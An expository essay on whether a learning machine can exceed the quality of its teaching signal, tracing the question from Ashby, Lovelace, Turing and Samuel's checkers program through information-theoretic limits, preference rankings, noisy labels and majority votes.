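# Can a learner's capability exceed the quality of its teaching signal?

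## The question and its terms

In machine learning, a program acquires part of its behaviour through training instead of a programmer writing all of it. The *teaching signal* is everything that tells the learner during training what to do or how well it did, such as examples to copy, marks for good and bad attempts, and test results. People supply much of this signal for AI systems by writing the text the systems learn from and by judging their answers. The question is whether such a system can become more capable than the people who train it, or whether the quality of the signal sets a *ceiling*, a level of capability that the learner cannot pass however long it trains on that signal. The answer bears on whether AI would have to surpass human ability slowly, with each generation of systems teaching the next, or could do so in a short time.

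### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), asked the question in nearly its present form in 1952. At one of the ten Macy conferences, which brought mathematicians and engineers together with physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists, he asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. He ruled out winning by looking further ahead, because a machine can win with poor judgement if it examines more moves than a person can, and he was interested in the judgement. The machine has to tell good positions from bad ones better than its designer can when both look equally far ahead.

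Ashby compared a machine's designer to a father who plays chess badly and wants his son to become a champion. The father can only give a weak player's advice, so a son who relies on it alone will play like him. Ashby's solution was for the machine to vary its play at random and keep variations based on whether it wins or loses. The father then only needs to know the rules and be able to tell a win from a loss.

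Julian Bigelow, an engineer whom the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the meetings lists in the core group from 1946, objected that randomness adds no information. He was right that a table of random numbers contains nothing about chess, but the won and lost games contain information about chess that the designer never had. In the introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, the editor concludes from Ashby's journal article on the chess question that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that sends it information.

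Ashby returned to the objection in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", a 1956 essay also included in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. He argued that producing right answers is easy if one does not mind producing wrong ones too. By his calculation, if the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are read as binary digits, each cubic centimetre of air spells out a given equation of thirteen symbols over a hundred thousand times a second. The skill lies in selecting the right answers, and a person can delegate selection. Ashby's example is a man deciding between two plumbers, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection between two options, or one bit. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory of 50,000, so his one-bit choice leads to a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

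The example also shows that the other bits come from the directory, which somebody had to compile. Ashby's amplifier lets a designer get more selection out than he puts in, but only where there is some other source of facts, such as a directory to consult or a game to win or lose.

The argument that a machine can surpass its designer doesn't establish how long this would take, and it may take a very long time. Ashby imagined a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. A machine that had to test every combination would face 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials, too many for a computer of any speed. If it could test each component separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one per second.

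### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The contrary view is a century older than Ashby's talk. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, an unfinished mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Applied to learners, this would mean that a learner cannot exceed what its programmer knows.

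Turing (1950) gave several answers in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, and the most relevant here concerns teaching. He proposed writing a simpler program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that imitates an adult's. The teacher, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict how the pupil will behave. A teacher, unlike someone who orders a calculation, does not have to know each step, so "what we know how to order" is a poor description of what a learning machine can do.

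This answers Lovelace's objection as she phrased it, but it doesn't show that a pupil can surpass a teacher. Schoolteachers know little of what goes on inside their pupils' heads, yet many pupils still end up worse at the subject than the teacher. Turing came closer to the point when he described learning as a search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "(or some other criterion)". He recommended a random element in the search, as Ashby did two years later. The parenthesis matters because a search that stops when the teacher is satisfied may go no further than the teacher can see. If the criterion is winning a game instead, the search has no such reason to stop.

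### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959 that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time, to play better checkers (draughts) than the person who wrote its program.

The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and chose its move assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of a count of the pieces on each side and sixteen numerical features of the position, such as control of the centre or the number of squares open to a player. Training could change the weight of each feature.

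To train, the program compared two scores after each move: the one it had given an earlier position and the one it now got by looking ahead from the current position. The newer score took in more of the game, so it deserved more trust. If it was higher, the earlier score had been too low, and the program increased the weights of the features that had raised the earlier score and reduced the weights of those that had lowered it. The program practiced by playing itself, as two players that Samuel named Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during play, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games, so that one lucky win would not be enough.

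Because people have disagreed ever since about how much of the skill was Samuel's, it helps to set out exactly what he supplied.

| Part of the program | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The rules of checkers | Samuel |
| The look-ahead search and the rules for stopping it | Samuel |
| The piece-advantage term, including its sign and the valuing of kings to ordinary pieces at 3 to 2 | Samuel, who kept it fixed |
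| The list of 38 candidate features | Samuel |
| The procedure for changing weights and swapping features | Samuel |
| Which 16 of the 38 features to use at a given time | Training |
| Whether each feature counts for or against a player | Training |
| How much each feature counts | Training |

Samuel also let the program follow published games by checkers masters, but gave no credit to a move for being a master's move. In a first series of 28 games of self-play, all sixteen features started with equal weights. The program played the first seven games extremely poorly. Amateurs who tried it during games 15 to 21 called it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was described as a better-than-average player. In a second series, after 13 or 14 games, the program detected that many features had started with the wrong sign, so it had been counting weaknesses as strengths. It could not invent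 features, and Samuel knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. He also tried and failed to define some ideas that experts seemed to use.

This only partly meets Ashby's challenge. The program always looked at least three moves ahead, and followed exchanges of pieces as far as twenty. Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that the machine by then consistently beat Samuel, and that Samuel attributed this to memory, accuracy and speed rather than to any knowledge unavailable to people. Some of its advantage over Samuel therefore came from the brute search that Ashby had ruled out. The improvement within the first series is better evidence, because the search procedure stayed the same while the weights changed.

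The result did not settle the argument, even for Samuel. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, disputed the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He cited checkers programs that defeat their programmers and concluded that machines can and do transcend some of their designers' limitations. Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

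Wiener and Samuel agreed about what the program did but differed over what counts as putting something into it. Samuel supplied the rules and the learning procedure, but not the weights. The weights were implicit in what he supplied, since the program arrived at them without outside help, but this does not imply that the program could play no better than Samuel. The best move in every checkers position is also implicit in the rules, yet a child who learns the rules in an afternoon still doesn't know all the best moves. Turing had already identified the mistake of assuming that whoever grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Working out consequences takes effort, and a learner can work out more of them than its teacher did.

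### How present systems learn

Samuel's program had sixteen adjustable weights, and a person had chosen what each of them measured. The systems at issue now are neural networks, in which neither is true. A neural network is a long formula containing a very large number of adjustable weights. Numbers go in, standing for the pixels of a picture or the words of a sentence. Each layer of the network multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer, until numbers come out at the far end. To train the network, a developer needs a measure of how bad an output is, called the loss, L. Calculus gives for each weight w the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed, and the training program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

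w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Repeated over many examples, these steps turn a network with random weights into one that performs the task. Nobody chooses what the individual weights will represent. Samuel knew of an early form of this approach. He expected it to lead to general-purpose learning machines but thought practical ones were a long way off.

A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It generates text by drawing one piece at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of existing text. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large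 loss. The teacher in pretraining is everyone who wrote the text, including both experts and cranks.

Developers then train the model further, often by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Turing described the principle in 1950 and taught a small machine a few things this way, though he pointed out how little information a reward conveys. The reward may come from a person, from a second model that predicts what a person would say, or from a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a computer program's tests, a proof checker, or the rules of a game.

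*Distillation*, the purest case of a machine taught by a machine, means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer may use it to put much of a large model's ability into a smaller, cheaper one.

### Capability and target

Judging whether a learner has surpassed its teacher requires a measure that does not depend on the teacher. *Capability* here means how well a learner performs a stated task, measured against the task's true goal. The *target* is the correct answer or best behaviour that the teaching is meant to convey, whether or not the teacher knows it. In checkers, the target is the move that gives the best result against sound play, and people taught the game for centuries without knowing that move in most positions.

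Samuel tested his program in two ways that bring out the difference. One was to pit it against human players. The other was to have it rank the legal moves at each point of a published master game and compute

C = (L − H) / (L + H),

where L is the number of legal moves that the program rated below the master's move and H the number that it rated above. A program that always agreed with the masters would score 1. But so long as the masters sometimes erred, a program that played better than they did would score less than 1, because it would prefer other moves where they had gone wrong. Agreement with experts is a fair measure for a beginner, and it fails at exactly the stage where a learner might be overtaking the experts.

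A learner can also improve steadily towards the wrong target. Samuel set the sign of the piece-advantage term himself because, with the sign reversed, the program would have got better and better at give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

### Three kinds of signal

A *demonstration* shows the learner what to do. Master games and pretraining text are both demonstrations. A *judgement* is somebody's opinion of what the learner did, such as a rater's choice of the better of two answers from a language model. A *checked result* comes from a verifier, which establishes, for example, that a program passed its tests, that a proof was valid, or that White won.

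These categories overlap more than their names suggest. A computer can count the eight pieces Black has left, but the value of a king, one and a half ordinary pieces, was Samuel's opinion. His program treated both in the same way. Software tests check results, but a person or model wrote the tests and may have left out an important case. It is useful to ask where someone's opinion enters a signal, because a teacher's limitations can enter there too.

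### Three meanings of "quality"

"A learner cannot exceed the quality of its teaching signal" sounds like one claim. It is at least three, depending on what quality means.

*Teacher skill* is how well the source of the signal performs the task itself. *Signal accuracy* is how often a single label, demonstration or judgement is right. Either can be high when the other is low. A gymnastics judge who can't perform the routines may still mark them very accurately, and a grandmaster's games may reach the learner full of copying errors. Ashby's father has little skill at chess but makes no mistakes about who won. *Signal information* is how much all the signals, taken together, reveal about the target. Information theory can define it exactly, and that definition implies a real limit on what the learner can learn from the signals.

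An invented example shows how the three differ. A packing shed exports apples that weigh 150 grams or more. The packer has no scale and judges by feel, sorting 70 of every 100 apples correctly at the speed of the line. To train a sorting machine, the packer takes more time and labels 1,000 apples, with weights spread evenly from 100 to 200 grams, and gets 800 right. The mistakes are random, and as likely on a very heavy apple as on one near 150 grams. The machine has a scale, and its designer has built in the assumption that a single weight divides the two classes, without specifying that weight.

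When the labels are sorted by weight, the share that read "export" jumps from about 20% below 150 grams to about 80% above it. The learner can locate the line from this jump, usually to within a gram. An error of one gram misplaces about 1% of the apples, so the learner is then right about 99% of the time. It has exceeded both the teacher's skill (70%) and the signal's accuracy (80%) without any other source of labels.

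The machine has not gone beyond the information in the signal. If the training set had contained no apples between 140 and 160 grams, the labels would have fit a line at 145 as well as a line at 155, and further training on them would not show which was right. If every apple had felt ten grams heavier to the packer than it was, the labels would have divided the apples at 140. The machine would then have found 140 precisely and sent underweight apples abroad.

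## The argument that the teacher sets a ceiling

One prominent supporter of the ceiling argument is David Silver, who helped build the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind and left to found Ineffable Intelligence. Silver thinks machines can surpass people, but doubts they will do so by learning from human knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he regards large language models as fundamentally limited for this reason, and is betting on reinforcement learning from a system's own experience instead.

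In full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Everything the learner finds out about the target reaches it through the teaching signal.
2. The signal omits part of the target.
3. No amount of processing can restore what the signal omits.
4. The learner's capability therefore has a ceiling, which the signal sets.

Even if every premise holds, this argument shows only that the learner's ceiling is below perfection, and that ceiling may be far above the teacher. The apple-sorting machine became much better than the packer with labels that were far from perfect. To show that the learner can be no better than the teacher, the argument also needs the premise that the signal omits whatever the teacher does not know.

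### Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

The premise about processing has a theorem behind it. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a target T, written H(T), is the average of log₂(1/p) over its possible values, where p is the probability of each. The *mutual information* between the target and a signal S is the amount by which the signal reduces that uncertainty on average:

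I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

Suppose a bottle of wine is equally likely to come from any of four plots, two on a hillside and two on the valley floor. The uncertainty about its plot is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A taster can tell hillside wine from valley wine but can't tell neighbouring plots apart. The taster's verdict narrows the four plots to two, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the verdict carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the plot. A learner that receives only the verdict can name the right plot at most half the time.

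If the taster also confuses hillside and valley at random in one tasting out of five, the verdict carries only about 0.28 bits, and the best guess is right 40% of the time. A learner can average out random errors, so repeated tastings with independent errors bring the total back towards 1 bit. The total can't exceed 1 bit, because no tasting distinguishes between the neighbouring plots.

The *data-processing inequality* makes this general. If a learner L gets everything it knows about the target from the signal, then

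I(T; L) ≤ I(T; S).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. One can split the information that the signal and the learner jointly hold about the target in two ways:

I(T; S) + I(T; L | S) = I(T; L) + I(T; S | L)

The term I(T; L | S) is the information the learner has about the target beyond what the signal contains, which is zero by hypothesis. The term I(T; S | L) is the information about the target that the signal contains but the learner lacks, and it can't be negative. So I(T; L) is at most I(T; S).

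Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set a network's initial weights. Li and colleagues show that these don't change the limit, because they are unrelated to the target. Their result is a mathematical version of Bigelow's objection to Ashby.

### The Human-Bounded Intelligence theorem

In *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) turned the argument into a theorem about what he calls Human-Bounded Intelligence. The theorem compares two errors for a learner f. The true error, R\*(f), is the learner's average error against the target. The human error, R_H(f), is its average error against the signals people gave, and is the only one of the two that can be measured during training.

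The argument rests on three assumptions. First, all information about the target during training comes through the human signal. Second, with enough data, training reduces the human error to its lowest possible value. The third, which he calls strict minimizer separation, is that every learner with the lowest possible human error has a true error at least γ above the lowest attainable, for some γ greater than zero. It follows that the learner's true error never settles less than γ above the lowest attainable, however large the learner is and however much data it gets.

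In the proof, perfect training brings the learner towards one with the lowest human error. By the separation assumption, any such learner has a true error at least γ above the best attainable. A continuity condition prevents the trained learner's true error from settling below that of the learner it approaches, so the gap remains.

The proof does not use the assumption about information. It relies almost entirely on the separation assumption, which restates the conclusion: if the best fit to human signals differs from the best answer, a learner that finds the best fit will miss the best answer. In the apple example, when the packer erred at random, the best fit to the labels was also the right answer, so γ was zero and the theorem implied no floor. When every apple felt ten grams too heavy, the best fit misplaced the tenth of the apples that weighed between 140 and 150 grams, so γ was 0.1.

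In the biased case, the error floor came from training the machine to agree with the packer. No information was missing there either, since anyone who knew about the ten grams could have corrected the line and sorted almost perfectly.

Rodriguez Dominguez also gives versions in six branches of mathematics. Two of them, in operator theory and PAC-Bayes learning theory, again assume that human signals lead the learner to something other than the truth. The information-theoretic version derives a limit from the rate–distortion function R(D), the smallest number of bits about the target that permits an average error as low as D. If human signals carry fewer bits than the best performance requires, the data-processing inequality forces a higher error. For example, naming every plot correctly takes 2 bits, but the wine taster supplies only 1.

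The version of this argument for systems trained on human ratings is false as stated. In it, the value that raters see is U\* + B, where U\* is the true value and B is a bias, and the conclusion is that training on ratings must lose true value whenever B differs between behaviours. But suppose raters score every answer at twice its true value. Then B equals U\*, which varies between answers, yet the best answer still gets the highest rating and training loses no true value.

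The theorem also covers how the floor can be removed. If a developer adds an outside check A, such as running a program or looking up a document, the information available rises from I(T; S) to I(T; S) + I(T; A | S). The information-theoretic version implies that the floor disappears once the check settles everything the human signals left open, provided that training uses the check.

### The experiments

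Rodriguez Dominguez first tested the theorem on human preferences. He trained three small language models on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers to predict which answer a person had preferred, then tested them on 300 new pairs. Over three runs, BERT-tiny was right 39.9% of the time, DistilRoBERTa 43.3% and RoBERTa-base 44.1%. He then mixed in a score from a fourth model, with 1.1 billion parameters, based on the probability that model assigned to each answer's wording. The best mixtures reached 45.8%, 44.0% and 46.5%, respectively.

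A coin would have scored 50%, and reversing every choice RoBERTa-base made would have given 55.9%. Flipping 40% of the training labels lowered BERT-tiny's score by only one percentage point, so it can't have been learning much from them. Larger training sets gave these results:

| Training pairs | BERT-tiny: human-only / mixed | DistilRoBERTa: human-only / mixed | RoBERTa-base: human-only / mixed |
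|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.373 / 0.411 | 0.355 / 0.395 | 0.349 / 0.384 |
| 4,000 | 0.410 / 0.409 | 0.406 / 0.409 | 0.397 / 0.409 |
| 8,000 | 0.429 / 0.427 | 0.446 / 0.430 | 0.444 / 0.428 |
| 16,000 | 0.437 / 0.461 | 0.441 / 0.447 | 0.457 / 0.465 |

The lowest score, 0.349, is about five standard errors below chance on a test of 300 pairs, which suggests a fault in the set-up or the scoring. According to the accompanying text, mixed signals matched or beat human-only ones at every size, but at 8,000 pairs human-only signals did better in all three models. Accuracy on human labels was mostly still rising, so there is no sign of a floor. Results from models this small, with so little data, could not distinguish a floor in the labels from the models' own failure to learn.

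Another problem with the test is that its scores measure agreement with further human choices, whereas the theorem is about how far a human-taught learner is from the truth. The added score came from a language model that had learned from human text, so it is a poor example of an outside check.

Two other tests did use a target independent of opinion. In one, the models had to pick the correct solution from pairs of one right and one wrong solution to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. The outside signal was whether a solution matched the answer key. Human-only scoring was right 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 98.3% when the human and outside signals had equal weight, and to 100% when the outside signal had at least three-quarters of the weight. This improvement is unsurprising, because the outside signal already identified the correct solution.

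The other test used HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Scoring by human style preferences picked the working program 48.1% of the time, and scoring by test results picked it 100% of the time. An equal mixture of the two did no better than style preferences alone, at 48.1%. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to the way he rescaled the two scores before adding them. If so, the mixture included the information needed to remove the errors, but the method of combining the scores discarded it.

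### Other sources of information

For most current systems, the premise that everything comes through the teacher is already false. Li and colleagues call a training loop *information-closed* if it only recycles what the learner and its data contain, and *information-open* if something outside keeps supplying facts about the target. With human data D and an outside signal S, the limit becomes

I(T; L) ≤ I(T; D) + I(T; S | D).

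The outside signal may come from a proof checker, a compiler or, in self-play, the result of a game. With such a signal, randomness is useful, as it was in Ashby's chess machine, because it produces varied attempts to select from using the signal.

A learner also brings assumptions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite the "no free lunch" theorem: if any pattern could lie behind the data, no learning method does better on average than any other. A learner that does well on new cases therefore owes part of its success to assumptions that fit the world. The apple machine's designer had built in the assumption of a single dividing weight, and without it the machine would have learned much less from the same thousand labels. Such assumptions reduce how much the learner has to find out from the signal, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

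### Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars

People can put information into a signal without knowing everything that can be learned from it. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. In the late 1500s the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night. Johannes Kepler used the records to discover that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe had not known, and Kepler's work led to Newton's theory of gravitation.

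Imagine an AI trained only on texts written up to 1601, to predict each position of Mars that Brahe will write down next. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky. Training strengthens whatever inside the AI helps predict when that will happen, whether or not Brahe could have predicted it himself.

The example works because Brahe's measurements did not depend on his theories. He believed that the Sun went round a motionless Earth, and a learner that copies his opinions will acquire that belief. A learner that predicts his measurements will instead learn about the motion of Mars. Pretraining text contains both opinions and measurements, so there is no single answer to how far its writers' ignorance limits a model trained on it.

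Predicting a text can require reasoning that its writer never did, even when the text doesn't record any outside phenomenon. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the name that a detective reveals at the end of a murder mystery, a model has to work out the culprit from the clues. The novelist may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues afterwards, without having to infer one from the other.

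They tested the idea on sequences built from eight symbols. A program used a table of probabilities to choose which symbol followed which, and wrote out 512 symbols at a time. It showed the network only part of the table. The network learned to use the visible part and to estimate the hidden part from the sequence, and its prediction error matched the theoretical value for a learner that does both. The program contained no procedure for estimating anything.

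It is less clear whether learning to predict orbits can teach a network Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, totaling 20 billion pieces of data. It predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on each planet, but its estimates of the force were poor. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted the network's estimates, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered the true law from a model that received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly.

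Newton's laws had generated all the training data, so the signal was not at fault. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the network's design. The original network split each coordinate into 7,000 separate bins, with nothing to indicate which bins were close together in space. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions so that the network learned to recover from small errors. Given 100 past positions, the network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). Given only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

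The researchers chose two positions knowing that Newton's equations need only the current position and the one before. The network also never wrote down a law, and the researchers found the force inside it because they knew what to look for. Networks that saw more past positions predicted better over long stretches, so training on prediction alone gave no reason to move from Kepler's laws to Newton's.

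Kepler's discovery of elliptical orbits from Brahe's data is enough to counter the argument that the teacher sets a ceiling. A network that works out the ellipse from similar data predicts planetary positions using a method Brahe never had. On other tasks, such as calculating forces, the same signal may leave a learner with nothing useful, depending on its design.

### Information and computation

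The rules of chess, like those of checkers, determine the best moves in every position. In the terms used above, H(best move | rules, position) = 0, so the rules leave no uncertainty for further information to remove. The data-processing inequality therefore sets no limit on a learner that knows only the rules, though a beginner has yet to do the calculation needed to find the best moves.

Mutual information does not reflect that work, because it measures what an observer with unlimited time could conclude. A learner may draw far fewer conclusions than its information supports, and so may a teacher. The learner can therefore surpass the teacher without additional information, by drawing conclusions the teacher missed.

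Several researchers have tried to measure information for learners with limited computation. *V-usable information*, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, counts only what a chosen family of models V can use:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V is the uncertainty that remains when the best model in V makes the predictions. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only practical models, decrypting a text raises its usable information, although processing adds no information by Shannon's measure. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a review of AI in physics, concludes from such measures that what data contain differs from what a limited observer can extract. *Computational relative entropy* (2025) describes the same gap in quantum theory, where an observer with limited computing power can't compress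 some states that have almost no entropy.

*Epiplexity*, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, separates the learnable structure in data from what looks like noise. Take all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and finish within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. For the program with the smallest total, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the apparent randomness. Data with a simple pattern need only a short program. Pure noise also needs only a short program, because it has no structure to learn. High epiplexity means a limited learner has a lot of structure to learn.

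They illustrated this with rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that a fixed rule updated 48 times. A language model had to predict the final row from the first. It soon predicted perfectly under rule 15 but made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, it kept improving as it trained, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and took the same amount of calculation to produce the data.

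An experiment with recorded chess games measures something closer to capability. One network was trained on each game's moves followed by the final position, and another on the final position followed by the moves. Both orders contain the same information. Predicting moves from a final position is harder, and the network trained to do this made more errors in training. But after further training on new tasks, it did as well as the other network on chess puzzles and was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

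Finzi and colleagues reject the argument that a model pretrained on human data can't surpass human intelligence because it can at best match the process that produced the data. Their examples support this objection to the argument's logic, since in each one a limited learner acquired structure that the generating process did not use. They also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a learner acquires, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task, so a high value doesn't guarantee capability.

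### What no signal reveals

The argument does hold where two different truths would produce the same signal. If a patient tells the doctor every day that the pain is bearable, but one day in three is bad, a learner with only those reports will misjudge at least a third of the days, however much it computes. In his causal version, Rodriguez Dominguez proves the general rule that when two possible answers produce the same signal and one of them has probability p, the error is at least the smaller of p and 1 − p.

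Rankings have this kind of gap. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better but not how much better. Suppose a model has to use one strategy for three requests because it can't tell them apart in advance. Strategy A is worth 10, 10 and 0 on the three requests, and strategy B is worth 9 on each. People prefer A on two of the three requests, although B is worth more in total, 27 against 20. If B were worth only 1 on each request, people would give the same rankings, but A would be much better overall. No number of rankings can show which of these situations the model is in.

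*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers a simplified language model whose later training only selects among strategies it already has. It proves that for every such model and every training method, even with unlimited, error-free rankings, there is some goal on which the result falls short of the best available by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, so the shortfall will be smaller for many goals. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that no method using rankings alone can always select the model people would most prefer. Both papers propose collecting the missing information by asking people how much better one answer is than another.

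People may also be unable to express everything they want. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person who gives feedback as a channel that can carry at most C bits about what that person wants. If there are M equally likely possibilities, and any mistake about which is the right one counts as a full error, the error rate is at least

1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possibilities and feedback that carries 4 bits, a learner is wrong at least half the time. Cao concludes that more labels can't remove this minimum error rate while the channel's capacity stays the same. This holds when the learner gets only one piece of feedback on each thing a person wants. Several pieces of feedback on the same thing may together carry more than 4 bits, but only if each adds something new. Three could carry up to 12 bits, enough to remove the minimum in this example. If the person has worked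 out only 4 bits about what they want, further questions will get the same 4 bits again.

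## Random errors, which a learner can average out

Repeated answers to one question help a learner only if their errors have different causes. A *random error* varies independently from case to case, while a *systematic error* recurs whenever the same kind of case comes up. A learner that pools many signals can average out the random errors, and may surpass its teachers even though it only imitates them.

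### Majority votes

Suppose three teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such teachers the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with fifteen, 95%. But taking the majority only helps if each teacher does better than chance. If each of three teachers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than any one of them.

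A learner that follows its teachers' majority vote does not always beat the best teacher. If one teacher is right 90% of the time and the other two are each right 60% of the time, their average accuracy is 70%, and their majority is right 79.2% of the time. The learner would do better to learn from the best teacher alone, if it could tell which one that was.

Shared mistakes limit the vote more severely. Suppose the three equal teachers share a misconception that makes them all wrong on a fifth of the questions. If each is still right 70% of the time overall, each must be right on 87.5% of the remaining questions. The majority of three is then right 76.6% of the time, and adding more teachers with the same misconception cannot raise that above 80%.

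### Noisy labels

A learner rarely sees many answers to one question. More often it gets one label for each of many cases, as the apple-sorting machine did, and pools the labels of cases that it treats as alike. Suppose chance flips each yes-or-no label with probability η. Score a correct label as +1 and a flipped one as −1. The average of n labels then tends towards 1 − 2η, while chance moves it up or down by roughly 1/√n. For the correct answer to stand out by a given margin, the number of labels has to grow roughly as

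1/(1 − 2η)².

This factor is 6.25 when 30% of the labels are wrong, 25 at 40%, 100 at 45% and 2,500 at 49%. At 50% the average is zero, and no number of labels is enough to learn from. Above 50%, more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

If fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random, the learner needs more examples, but the flips don't limit the accuracy it can eventually reach. The error rate must be below one half for every kind of case, not just on average. If 20% of labels are wrong because the labeller always misjudges one kind of case, the learner will misjudge it too.

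The learner also has to average the labels instead of memorising them. *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation* (Lewis and Fu, 2026) cites findings that deep networks can memorise even random labels but tend to learn the clean patterns first. A network that trains too long on a small, noisy set may therefore lose some of its earlier gains.

### A student fitted to a teacher's answers

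When the answers are numbers, the effect of the two kinds of error has an exact form. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, derive it for linear regression. Each case has d numerical inputs, collected in a vector X, which follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with covariance matrix Σ. The right answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, Xᵀβ. The teacher uses slightly wrong weights, β + δ, and adds a random error of variance τ² to each answer. The student sees n of the teacher's answers and picks the weights that fit them with the smallest total squared error. On new cases, its average squared error against the right answer is

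error = δᵀΣδ + τ²d/(n − d − 1),

provided n is greater than d + 1. The term δᵀΣδ is the error due to the teacher's wrong weights, and the student inherits all of it. The other term is the remaining effect of the teacher's random errors. It shrinks as examples accumulate, and it is larger when the student has more weights to estimate.

Suppose there are ten inputs, Σ is the identity matrix (the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1), δᵀδ = 0.1 and τ² = 1. The teacher's answers then have an average squared error of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The student matches the teacher after 21 examples. Its error falls to 0.1 + 10/100 = 0.2 after 111 examples and to 0.1 + 10/10,000 = 0.101 after 10,011, but never below 0.1.

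Comparing the learner with the teacher won't reveal this floor, because both make the same error. A learner that then searches for answers the teacher overrates can end up further from the truth than the floor implies.

Training on real outcomes removes the error floor, but outcomes are often noisier than a teacher's answers. Suppose they scatter around the right answer with variance 4. By the same calculation, the teacher's answers produce the better student up to 311 examples, and outcomes do after that. At 311 examples, either student has an error of 0.133. A student fitted to an equal mixture of outcomes and the teacher's answers has half that error, 0.067, if the random errors in the two sources are independent.

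Sudjianto and Burakov also tried both kinds of training on 231,521 credit card complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, where the task was to predict which complaints would end in a payment to the customer. A student trained on the probabilities from a simple statistical model made decisions exactly as costly as that model's, while a student trained on the actual outcomes lowered the cost by 8%. The teacher was a fixed formula that gives the same complaint the same probability every time, so it had no random error for the student to remove.

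Whether an error is random depends partly on the student. Even when a teacher follows a fixed formula, its mistakes can behave like random ones if the student cannot see what causes them. For example, a teacher might wrongly give weight to the day of the week, while the student is never told the day. The teacher's mistakes then look like noise to the student, and they average out if the day is unrelated to everything the student does see. Sudjianto and Burakov prove this for the linear case.

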